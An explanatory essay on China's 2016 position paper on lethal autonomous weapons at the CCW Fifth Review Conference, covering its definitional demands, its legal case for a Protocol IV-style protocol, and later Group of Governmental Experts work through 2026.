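# China's 2016 position paper on lethal autonomous weapons

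## What was the paper, and what was being decided when China submitted it?

In December 2016 the Chinese government submitted a position paper of about a page on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to a disarmament conference in Geneva. LAWS are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though governments had no agreed definition at the time. The conference was the Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Parties normally hold one every five years to check how the treaty is working and decide on new work. Diplomats had been discussing LAWS informally under the CCW since 2014, and in 2016 they had to decide whether to set up a formal group.

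China asked states to agree first on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, doubted that these weapons could comply with the laws of war, supported a binding protocol on their use, and backed further expert meetings.

### The treaty and the rules behind it

The CCW itself bans no particular weapon. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, describes it as "a chapeau Convention and five annexed Protocols". The protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war, and each state chooses which ones to join. More protocols can be added, and a new one takes effect six months after twenty states consent to it. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the treaty had 123 parties, 91 of which had joined the protocol on explosive remnants. China belonged to all five protocols,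 as one of its diplomats told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2016, in a speech excerpted in *Correspondents' Reports China* (2016).

The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a new mandate, as Wareham (2014) pointed out in *Report on Activities*. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on LAWS. Much of what follows about who said what in Geneva rests on detailed notes by her and other campaigners, who wanted a particular outcome. In her account of the 2016 talks, also titled *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2016) recalled that consensus had limited earlier efforts. When states wanted more than they could get through the CCW on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and on cluster munitions a decade later, they wrote a treaty elsewhere.

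The CCW is based on international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Two of that law's rules come up constantly in arguments about LAWS. Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. States must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it, which diplomats call a weapons review. For parties to Additional Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions, this duty comes from Article 36.

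### Three years of informal talks

LAWS first came before a UN body on 30 May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on them to the Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded, including China. That November, the CCW's parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014. Because the meeting was informal, the chair would write up the discussion "under his own responsibility", and governments did not have to approve the text.

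Three such meetings were held, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, and attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then 94. Invited academics spoke on the technology, law, ethics and military uses, and delegates questioned them. "Meaningful human control", a phrase for the human involvement that many states and campaigners want in any use of force, became the common reference point, though the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

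Unlike at the first two meetings, participants at the third could agree by consensus on recommendations to the Review Conference, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted in *More talks in 2016 but little ambition*. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the meeting, took the recommendations through four drafts in a week. The result was a mild recommendation that states "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which would look for "possible recommendations on options".

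The GGE was to identify the characteristics of LAWS and work out a provisional definition. It would also consider ethics, compliance with humanitarian law, and the risks of an arms race and of armed groups acquiring the weapons. China told the closing session that it was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. Wareham does not say why China was dissatisfied.

By the preparatory meeting of 31 August to 2 September, the GGE had wide support. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele 2016) lists 27 states, including China, that explicitly endorsed the recommendation. The United States thought a formal group was premature and wanted more informal discussion first. Russia was also cautious, arguing that the weapons had no standard definition and that none was in operation. India spoke more vaguely of continued consideration. China's other intervention on the GGE was to support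 Pakistan's request that the chair rotate among regions.

### What the Review Conference decided

The conference ran from 12 to 16 December 2016. Pakistan's ambassador Tehmina Janjua presided, and 89 parties attended. On the last day, the conference adopted its decisions, the first of which was to establish the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

According to the United Nations document, the parties agreed to set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous ...". The group had to work "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention" and follow the April recommendations. It would meet for ten days in 2017 and report to that year's meeting of the parties. The first five days would be in April, or in August if the money did not arrive by 1 March, and the other five in November. Amandeep Singh Gill, India's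 disarmament ambassador, would chair the group.

That mandate does not cover negotiation. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, had asked for four weeks of work in 2017, leading up to treaty negotiations in 2018. It had also complained that a group asked to find "options" was redundant, since everyone already knew the options and could write them down in an hour or two. Acheson (2016), in *Need more than "slow but steady" when lives are at stake*, wrote that states had taken "the most minimal steps possible" on every issue before them.

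Other campaigners were more hopeful. Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) pointed out that earlier GGEs had led to binding protocols. A GGE made a treaty more likely but didn't guarantee one. The CCW had also used such groups for landmines and cluster munitions, the two subjects that dissatisfied states eventually took to other forums.

Russia came closest to stopping the formal group. It had argued all year that one was premature, and its objection would have been enough under the consensus rule. Arms Control Today's *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban* reported that Russia did not block the decision.

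### The document China submitted

The Chinese delegation to CCW (2016) dated its paper 12 December, the day the conference opened. No individual's name appears on it. The English text is a little over 500 words long, with an opening paragraph on the pace of the technology and four points under Roman numerals. Point I is about definition and scope. Point II, the longest, covers the laws of war and the proposed protocol. In point III, China set out what LAWS might be good for and what damage they might do, and called on states to be cautious in using them. Point IV is a single sentence about the talks.

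The paper seems never to have had an official document number. The United Nations list of the conference's documents has seven numbered working papers, including two from Cuba, one of them on autonomous weapons, but it does not include China's. A German paper on LAWS for the same conference also has no number. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it online under "Other documents" and in English only. China's paper probably circulated in the same way. No Chinese version appears to be publicly available, which matters because several of the arguments about this short paper depend on a word or two.

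Most readers will find the paper as an unofficial plain-text copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, which labels it "enacted" by the Chinese central government. The label is a mistake, or at best left over from a form designed for statutes. The paper is a statement of views that China's delegation gave to other delegations, and it has no legal force in China or elsewhere.

### In what sense the paper was first

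China had spoken about these weapons before December 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* could be misread on this point, because it reported that China "for the first time shared its views" on them in a position paper.

Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, dated China's first public statement on lethal autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council debate of May 2013. At the first expert meeting, in 2014, China skipped the general exchange of views but spoke in the technical session. It said more in 2015, when its delegate called the "prospect of cold-blooded killing" by such weapons "worrisome", warned that they could upset the strategic balance between states, and said it was better to take precautions than to deal with the aftermath. China also proposed a pre-emptive ban on "certain evil weapons" at that meeting and repeated the idea in 2016. It is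 not clear from the record which weapons it meant.

China said a lot in April 2016 but took few positions. Its delegate observed that experts were promising safe systems while others, including Stephen Hawking, warned that AI might cause human extinction. When states were asked for a definition, China declined to give one and asked whether they could find something "agreeable to all". It saw some value in weapons reviews but called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" with deficiencies. It also asked who would answer for a faulty system if programmers were responsible for their products. Wareham concluded that China had spent much of the meeting reacting to other states without revealing its own position, as it had at earlier meetings. China was even less specific in its speeches to UN bodies in New York that April and October, which *Correspondents' Reports China* reproduces. It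 said that it attached great importance to the discussions and supported more of them.

Much of the December paper resembles these remarks. The insistence on an agreed definition, the doubts about weapons reviews and the worry about accountability had all come up in April, some of them as questions, and China now put them in writing as its own view. Governments had been able to submit papers before the 2015 and 2016 expert meetings, and five did so each time, but China did not submit one for either meeting.

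The paper's support for a protocol was also new. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that China had said for the first time that it saw a need for a new international instrument on LAWS. The earlier phrase "evil weapons" had been a vague step in this direction, but supporting a binding protocol on a named class of weapons was more specific. So the paper was China's first written position on LAWS and its first explicit support for new law on them, though China had already spoken about them and expressed alarm.

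Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, counts the 2016 paper as the first of two Chinese position papers for the GGE, although the GGE did not exist until four days after the date on the paper. Xinhua (2021) reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented another paper that year as China's "first proposal" on regulating military uses of AI. The two descriptions are compatible if the 2016 paper is read as addressing one class of weapon and the 2021 paper as addressing military AI in general.

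### Point IV and the formal group

In point IV, China welcomed the progress made so far and supported further in-depth discussion "in the form of expert meetings within the CCW framework". It did not mention a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is odd because states were deciding that week whether to create one.

"Informal meetings of experts" was the CCW's name for the 2014–2016 format. If China meant the phrase literally, it was asking for that format to continue, which would put it close to the American view of three months earlier. A GGE had to submit a report to the parties and raised expectations of a concrete outcome, whereas an informal meeting produced only the chair's account.

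The literal reading conflicts with China's record, though. China had endorsed the GGE at the preparatory meeting. It had also asked for the widest possible participation, including by developing countries, and Wareham had argued in 2015 that a GGE would help with that because the UN would translate the key documents. The phrase can also cover both formats, since a GGE works through meetings of experts. Most likely, China either chose wording that would fit whatever the conference decided or did not bother to avoid it. A Chinese-language text might show whether the delegation meant the informal format specifically.

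China's conduct at the conference supports the same conclusion. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) lists China as a speaker in the opening exchange on 12 December and in both main committees the next day, including the one that dealt with LAWS, but it gives only names. After the opening day, Acheson (2016) wrote in *The evolutionary imperative of the CCW* that a few states remained hesitant about formal work, without saying which. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which followed the question closely, named Russia as the only country to reject it outright during the year. China joined the consensus on 16 December, though it is harder to tell whether it did so with any enthusiasm.

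### Where China stood among other states

By the end of the conference, 19 states were calling for a ban on LAWS, up from nine at the start of the year and 14 after the April meeting. Argentina, Panama and Peru joined the call on the conference's opening day, and Guatemala and Venezuela followed. Most of the 19 were Latin American, and none was a leading military power. Since 2013, 78 countries had stated a view on the subject.

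Campaigners kept no comparable tally of opponents. In April 2016 Israel, the United Kingdom and Canada said they did not favour a ban, at least for the time being, while France, Italy and Switzerland called one premature. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey thought existing law was sufficient. In 2015 the United States and Israel had said explicitly that they were keeping open the option of acquiring such weapons. That left most of the 78 somewhere in between. They wanted some kind of human control but had not yet said what law, if any, should require it.

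China was not among the 19, and campaigners did not count it as a supporter of a ban. Its position also differed from that of the other large military powers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to conclude that LAWS required new international law. The United States dropped its earlier reluctance and, like France and the United Kingdom, supported the GGE, but all three wanted it to focus on sharing good practice and making weapons reviews more transparent.

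## How does the paper say autonomous weapons should be defined?

China wanted new law on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but it wanted states to agree on a definition first. In point I, the Chinese delegation to the CCW called definition and scope "the precondition and basis" for discussing anything else about the weapons. It listed three core questions for states to settle and four distinctions that should define the scope. It did not answer the questions, and China did not offer its own list of the weapons' characteristics until 2018.

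Later in the paper, China stated that lethal autonomous weapons could not make proportionate decisions or effectively tell soldiers from civilians. It made these broad claims even though nobody has defined this class of weapon. China must have had some idea of what the weapons were, but it did not share it.

### Whether the weapons already existed

China opened the paper by saying that autonomous platforms were developing rapidly, both in research and in use. It described LAWS as "closely related" to existing weapons and to new ones still in development. It then said that most states denied having LAWS, but did not say whether China was one of them.

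These statements can all be true only because LAWS are left undefined. A government can field a weapon that picks its own targets and honestly deny having LAWS if it reserves the term for more advanced weapons. The phrase "closely related" allows this, since a weapon can be related to LAWS without being one of them.

*红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote for the April 2016 expert meeting, used a much broader definition. It covered any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. That included many weapons that armed forces already had, such as missile and rocket defences, some torpedoes, and loitering munitions that search a wide area for targets. The ICRC thought the breadth was an advantage because experience with these weapons could inform the debate about new ones.

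### The three core questions

China first asked about levels of autonomy and the criteria for judging them. Autonomy could be measured by how little a person does, how complicated the machine's decisions are, or how far and how long it can roam. These measures rank weapons differently. A landmine, for example, goes off with no person involved but is not sophisticated. China did not say which measure it preferred. The ICRC doubted that a purely technical scale was the best approach and suggested looking at what people do in the targeting process.

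China also wanted states to work out how automation, autonomy and remote control differ. Remote control is easy to distinguish because an operator watches a screen, chooses the target and fires. Automation usually means that a machine follows fixed rules, while autonomy lets it vary its response to its surroundings. But many experts had told the ICRC that there was no clear technical line between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and that both raised the same legal and ethical problems. If they were right, states would have to draw the line by political choice. They would also have a motive to draw it so that their own weapons counted as automated, because the treaty would not cover those.

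China was most emphatic about the human role. It said the role needed "a strict definition", which "vague concepts" such as "human judgement" or "meaningful human control" could not replace.

### Why the two phrases would not do

In 2016, China rejected both "human judgement", the American wording, and "meaningful human control", the wording used by campaigners and many other states. It still assumed that people have a role, since it asked for a strict definition of that role.

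The complaint about vagueness was fair. The ICRC wanted human control but admitted that nobody had made clear what would make it "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". It was also unclear whether the wide agreement on human control rested on law, ethics, military practice or policy. The American phrase is no more precise, and it is compatible with having the weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit developing or using LAWS.

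The ICRC's paper gives a good idea of what a stricter definition would have to specify. People can control a weapon when they program it, when they decide to activate it, and while it is running. Nobody doubts that they have control in the first two stages, but there is dispute over whether that makes up for having little or no control once the weapon is choosing targets. A drafter would therefore have to say when a person must decide, and whether that person must choose the individual target or only a type of target and an area. The drafter would also need rules on how predictable and reliable the weapon must be, what the operator must know about it and its surroundings, whether someone must be able to switch it off, and who is accountable for the result.

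China took no position on any of these, which weakens its objection. Because it offered no replacement for the two phrases, the human role was no better defined than before.

### The four distinctions of scope

On scope, China wanted states to separate military uses from civilian ones, offensive from defensive, lethal from non-lethal, and "anti-personnel" from "auxiliary". Presumably it meant to cover only military, offensive, lethal and anti-personnel uses, but it did not say so. It also did not say whether a weapon had to meet all four conditions.

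The distinctions also depend on how a machine is used, and one machine can have several uses. For example, a drone that delivers parcels can also drop a grenade. The ICRC had already raised a further problem with separating offence from defence, which is that humanitarian law treats both as attacks, so a defensive weapon has to follow the same rules as an offensive one. The ICRC did accept that the difference might matter ethically or militarily.

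"Anti-personnel and auxiliary" is an odd pair. Anti-personnel weapons are usually contrasted with anti-materiel weapons, which are used against objects, but "auxiliary" sounds more like reconnaissance or resupply. A weapon for destroying tanks would fit neither category. This may be a translation error, but there is no public Chinese text to check it against.

### Two weapons put through the list

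A ship's automatic missile defence is a radar-guided gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it on. A loitering munition, by comparison, is an explosive drone that circles until its sensors find something matching a target description and then dives on it.

| China's test | Ship's missile defence | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | Selects and fires alone, close to the ship | Selects and attacks alone, perhaps for hours over a wide area |
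| Automation, autonomy or remote control | Not remote control; probably automated | Not remote control; automated or autonomous, depending on the line |
| Human role | Crew activates it, watches it and can switch it off | Operator sets the area and target type, and may be unable to recall it |
| Civilian or military | Military | Military |
| Offensive or defensive | Defensive | Usually offensive |
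| Anti-personnel or auxiliary | Neither | Anti-personnel if it hunts people; neither if it hunts tanks |
| Lethal or non-lethal | Non-lethal against a missile, lethal against a crewed aircraft | Lethal against people or crewed vehicles |

China's four distinctions clearly sort the extreme cases. A munition that seeks out and attacks people is on the worrying side of all four, and a delivery robot is on the harmless side. The ship's gun probably would not be a concern either, if being defensive is enough.

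States would argue about the cases in between. China's distinctions do not settle whether a munition that searches for tanks counts, given that tanks have crews, whether the same munition becomes defensive when an army uses it to guard its own coast, or whether the naval gun counts when the navy sets it to fire at small boats with people in them. Even the munition that searches for people could fall outside the definition if its owner persuaded other states that it only follows fixed rules and is therefore automated.

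### Should a definition come first?

There is a sensible case for settling the definition first, as China proposes. Governments cannot promise to give up a weapon they cannot identify, and soldiers and exporters need to know what a ban covers. Dual-use technology makes the weapons harder to define. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the group's debate on 31 August 2026, records India's worry that a loose description would hamper civilian research, because the components have more peaceful uses than military ones. China argued that day that too narrow a scope would create loopholes and too wide a scope would hold back technology.

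Because decisions require consensus, making the definition a precondition would let a state that does not want a treaty hold up all other work indefinitely by objecting to the definition. Other states could take advantage of this even if China did not intend it.

The alternative is to start with a broad working description and refine it later. Pakistan told the GGE that no CCW instrument had begun with a perfect description of its subject. Norway argued that a description imposes no obligations by itself and would be easier to narrow later than to widen. It did not even mind including ships' close-in defences, since they raise few concerns about human control and the rules would barely affect them.

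This works well for rules such as a duty to be able to switch the weapon off, but badly for an outright ban, because a ban on everything that selects and attacks targets would take away missile defences that navies rely on. How precise the definition needs to be therefore depends on what states want the law to do, so it is hard to settle before they discuss the law. In 2016, the ICRC had suggested that states could get around this problem by working out the limits that human control requires, which might well identify the same weapons as a definition would.

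### The description the GGE adopted in 2026

The GGE eventually chose a broad description. Its June 2026 draft covered any weapon, or group of weapons, whose linked components "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core". The draft's wording is close to the ICRC's formula of ten years earlier, though Norway regarded "identify" as a big concession because a weapon now had to do all three things to be covered. In August the ICRC endorsed the draft as "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but asked for a separate prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

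States disagreed to the end about how the definition should treat lethality. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) had already provided that a system could meet the description even if it could be used without killing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had also removed wording that defined "lethal". On 31 August the United States, India and Israel asked for the words "with lethal force". China wanted to specify that LAWS are designed to kill people and can do so.

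China had a precedent for this wording, since the blinding-laser protocol it had named as its model in 2016 covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Norway replied that few weapons are designed specifically to kill people, that design intent is hard to prove, and that such wording would limit the description to anti-personnel systems. China also asked the group to delete a sentence that allowed a weapon to count as a LAWS even if a person had set its potential targets. China called the sentence vague and feared it would cover ordinary missiles. In den Bosch warned that removing parts of the package would tear the text apart.

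He settled the design question on 4 September, hours before the GGE adopted its report. In a statement that the United Nations transcribed, he called the text a "working characterization" and said that it depended on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers had intended. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function. He also explained an exception for attacks in which people choose the specific target or "specific group of targets". The exception covers a particular formation that the attackers have identified, but not a class of targets from which the machine makes its own choice.

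On that reading, a loitering munition that looks for any tank in an area is a LAWS, but the same munition sent against one identified tank column is not. Brazil had worried about this exception because a weapon might search for its assigned target for hours or days while conditions changed. The ship's gun appears to be covered, since the crew does not select each missile it shoots at, although states kept the option to exclude particular types later.

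The GGE got this far without a scale of autonomy or a line between automation and autonomy. It dealt with the human role separately, by requiring "control and human judgment". Apart from omitting "meaningful", this is much the same wording that China had called vague. But in den Bosch told a September preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, that the report also specified how people were to exercise this control and judgment. That partly provides the strictness China had asked for. Türkiye, however, stated for the record that the words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. In November, the ICRC returned to the older phrasing with "meaningful" in the title of its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

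China and Russia both joined the consensus in September and welcomed the report. Russia had complained in 2016 that LAWS had no standard definition. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia still refused in November to accept the word "negotiate" in the Review Conference's final report, even though there was now a working definition.

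## What legal and ethical case does the paper make, and does it support a new protocol?

In point II of the paper, China called for a new, legally binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons (Protocol IV). But some steps in its argument are weak, and Protocol IV is an odd model because states banned blinding lasers for reasons largely unrelated to the ones China gave.

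### The argument in point II

China argued roughly as follows:

1. International humanitarian law governs the use of LAWS "in principle".
2. It is doubtful whether LAWS are capable of distinction.
3. They cannot make proportionate decisions.
4. It is difficult to hold anyone accountable for their use.
5. National weapons reviews help, but they vary from state to state and have no binding force.
6. So there is a legal gap, which a binding protocol should fill.

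China called the problems with distinction, proportionality and accountability "considerable uncertainties", yet it expressed no uncertainty about proportionality. In point III it dropped its doubt about distinction too, stating that LAWS "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians". The word "effectively" leaves some room, but the change matters because testing could resolve a doubt, whereas a flat inability is a reason to keep the weapons away from civilians altogether. China gave no evidence for either version. Point III is more of a political appeal, so its wording may just be less careful.

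China also called LAWS a "method of warfare". In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the ICRC, Lawand (2006) explains that lawyers use "means" for the tools of war and "methods" for the ways of using them. "Method" fits China's focus on use, though the word may be an accident of translation.

### What existing law already forbids

If LAWS cannot judge proportionality, many uses of them are already unlawful, and it is unclear what a protocol would add. Schmitt had made this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) against Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey took a similar view in April 2016.

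Schmitt separated weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. Biological weapons are always unlawful, while a rifle is lawful but shooting a civilian with it is not. A weapon is unlawful in itself if its users could never aim it at a military target in the circumstances it was built for. But even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians can be lawful where there are none, for example when it attacks tanks in a remote desert or when warships launch it far from shipping lanes. If Schmitt is right, China's claim about distinction shows that armies must not use such weapons in towns, not that the law has a gap.

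On proportionality, Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to become good at assessing military advantage soon, because it depends so much on context. Destroying a tank that is firing on your troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front. He proposed that people set a low limit in advance on the civilian harm the weapon may cause when attacking a target such as a tank, and adjust it as the fighting changed. Anyone who launched the weapon where excessive harm was likely would have broken the law, even if the machine chose the target. The machine's inability to judge proportionality may therefore not matter, as long as a person has made that judgment.

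This is a good reply, but it works best when the battlefield stays as the person expected. A weapon may search for hours, and the law has no specific rule on how long an earlier judgement remains valid. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that civilian harm would be excessive, which is hard to do once they have lost contact with the weapon.

Accountability is a harder problem for Schmitt's side. If an operator tests a weapon properly and sends it somewhere sensible, but an unforeseen fault makes it attack a school bus, a court would struggle to convict the operator or the programmer of a war crime, since neither intended the attack. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, warned that nobody might be accountable under existing international criminal law. Schmitt compared malfunctions to a missile losing its guidance.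 That comparison is fair for rare breakdowns but less convincing when the fault lies in the choice of target, because commanders normally answer for that decision.

### Why national reviews leave a gap

China's complaint about weapons reviews was a better argument. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires these reviews but does not specify how states should carry them out. Lawand found that only a limited number of states were known to have review procedures, and did not list China among them. Six states had given the ICRC the documents that set up their procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom said they carried out reviews but did not share their instructions.

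China was therefore right that reviews vary, but only partly right that they lack binding force. Additional Protocol I requires China and every other party to review new weapons, and Lawand thought this duty arguably bound all states. But one government's conclusion does not bind another. Two governments could review the same loitering munition in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would have to publish its reasons.

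According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China itself reveals very little about its reviews, and other major powers disclose similarly little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

Shared rules would help here even if Schmitt is right about existing law, because a treaty gives all its parties the same answer about whether a weapon is lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, notes that Sweden and India wanted a protocol on blinding lasers even though they thought the weapons were already unlawful. Sweden argued that a general principle "does not suffice" when states need a definite answer about a particular weapon.

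The gap, then, is mostly a lack of specific, shared rules. States were still arguing about this at the Review Conference of November 2026. Løvold reported that one draft would have had a new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

The ICRC had asked in August for rules that go further. It wanted to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. In its paper, China had mentioned only soldiers and civilians, overlooking soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

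The ICRC also wanted to limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Existing law also allows attackers to strike a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but an autonomous weapon might hit the bus after it has returned to civilian service. The ICRC's account of what the law lacks is much more precise than the one China gave in 2016.

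### What Protocol IV bans

States adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, reproduced its text and described the negotiations, which she had followed for the ICRC. It has four short articles:

- Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if they also have other combat functions. It also bans their transfer to any state or armed group.
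- Article 2 requires armed forces to take feasible precautions, including training, against blinding people with other lasers.
- Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate laser use, such as use against optical equipment.
- Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling loss of sight with no prospect of recovery. It sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200.

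The protocol does not ban development, production or stockpiling. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The ban on transfer was included because Austria pressed for it, arguing that a party might otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol that would use it.

The negotiators acted just before the weapons went on sale in large numbers. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, had advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair and stated in a leaflet that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. An American company was about to manufacture a rifle-mounted laser for the US Army that could blind people up to a kilometre away. The United States had been the only state to oppose a protocol at the preparatory meeting in January, but it reversed its policy on 1 September, and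 the wording of the new policy heavily influenced Article 1.

China had said little about the subject before the conference, but on the second day it announced that it was ready to negotiate. It then objected to a German draft that would have banned ordering soldiers to blind people. China thought this was too weak because it would not cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. The US Army cancelled its laser that October, and Norinco apparently withdrew its own from the market.

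China had good reason to think of Protocol IV in 2016. It had helped to negotiate the protocol and, according to Human Rights Watch, had praised it in 1996 as the first ban on an inhumane weapon before anyone had used the weapon.

### What a "similar" protocol would cover

China did not explain what "similar to" meant. It may have meant only that the new rules should be a binding CCW protocol, agreed before the weapons became common. If it also meant that the content should be similar, states could not use or transfer weapons specifically designed to kill people without human control, but they could still develop, build and stockpile them. States would also have to take precautions with other autonomous weapons.

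China's wording is narrower than Protocol IV because it mentions use but not transfer, although "issues related to" use might include transfer. It is also vaguer, because China did not write that the protocol should ban anything and could equally have meant it to set conditions for lawful use. China did not call for a ban on use until 2018.

Not banning production did little harm with lasers, because the two best-known programmes ended anyway, but it would matter more with LAWS. A remotely piloted drone might need only new software to choose its own targets, so a state could prepare for years without breaking a ban on use, then switch the function on in wartime. Crootof pointed out that violations would also be very difficult to establish, partly because autonomy is hidden. Witnesses to a drone strike, for example, cannot see whether a person or a program picked the target.

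The history of Protocol IV also counts against China's demand that states settle the definition first. The draft sent to the 1995 conference had no definition of blindness. Negotiators wrote one while working on the ban, in the four half-day sessions the chair had set aside. They also argued about "specifically designed", which France took to mean "exclusively" and the United States did not. According to Doswald-Beck, nobody proposed a technical description of the weapon.

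### Is a blinding laser a good precedent?

Human Rights Watch saw the ban on blinding lasers as a good precedent for autonomous weapons. States had banned the lasers before they reached the battlefield, and the ban had not held back useful technology. Armies kept their laser-guided weapons, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct sight. Human Rights Watch also recalled an argument that had helped to persuade militaries, which was that blinding lasers would be cheap and would spread, so rich countries would have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, and everyone would be better off if nobody had them. The same could be true of small autonomous drones.

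Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) drew the more tactical lesson that Sweden and others helped win over many of the major military powers by agreeing to limit the ban to anti-personnel weapons.

Crootof disagreed. She listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, based on her own historical research and a similar study by Sean Watts. Among them are that the weapon is not very effective, that there are other ways to do the same job, that the ban is clear and narrow, and that other states can identify violations. She found that only one of the twelve, pressure from civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

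Blinding lasers were much easier to ban because states knew exactly what they were giving up and could still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Autonomous weapons were already in service and could do things that people cannot, such as react at superhuman speed. Autonomy is also a function that engineers can add to a drone, a naval gun or a torpedo, rather than a single kind of device like a blinding laser, so a ban on it could affect weapons throughout an arsenal.

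Human Rights Watch acknowledged this difference but argued that it made a ban more urgent, because autonomous weapons could transform war and blinding lasers could not. Crootof's point was about whether states would accept a ban, and the greater urgency does not make them more willing to, though it may be a good reason to want one. Her argument is weaker against regulation than against a ban. She wanted new law herself, ideally a separate framework treaty with protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

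*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) drew instead on the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on landmines, which restricts how armies use mines but does not ban all of them. That protocol fits China's phrase "issues related to the use" at least as well as Protocol IV does.

The two cases also rest on different principles. The objection to blinding lasers was mainly the injury they cause to soldiers. Doswald-Beck recalled that the campaign was harder because the lasers are not indiscriminate weapons, and many officials readily accepted limits to protect civilians but not limits on what armies could do to enemy soldiers. China's objection to LAWS was mainly about civilians, and a missile causes the same wounds whether a person or a machine chose the target. Protocol IV is therefore a good precedent for acting early through the CCW, but it is little help in drafting rules on how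 a weapon chooses its targets.

### The ethical case in point III

China began point III by saying that LAWS have an advantage in dangerous missions involving nuclear, biological or chemical threats. A machine can enter a contaminated area without risking a soldier's life. However, many of these missions, such as measuring radiation, do not require a weapon.

China then warned that developing and using LAWS would lower "the threshold and cost of war" and so make wars easier to start and more frequent. It did not explain why, but the usual argument is that leaders find it easier to go to war when fewer of their own soldiers will die. Crootof had the same worry. On that argument, keeping soldiers out of danger, which China had just praised, also makes war more likely. The argument also applies to remotely piloted drones and long-range missiles, so it is not specific to autonomy.

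China's warning that LAWS make war more likely raises a risk that humanitarian law does not address, since that law regulates how states fight, not whether they go to war. But the protocol China wanted would do little about this risk, because it would cover only the use of LAWS, and China had blamed their development as well.

China's last objection was that LAWS could easily kill or wound innocent people indiscriminately. Like the warning about more frequent wars, this objection concerns the weapons' consequences. It would be much weaker if engineers built a machine that recognised civilians more reliably than soldiers do. That improvement would not weaken the warning about more frequent wars, because a more capable weapon might make war even more tempting.

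### Dignity and the Martens Clause

Many opponents of LAWS also argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone is an affront to human dignity, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

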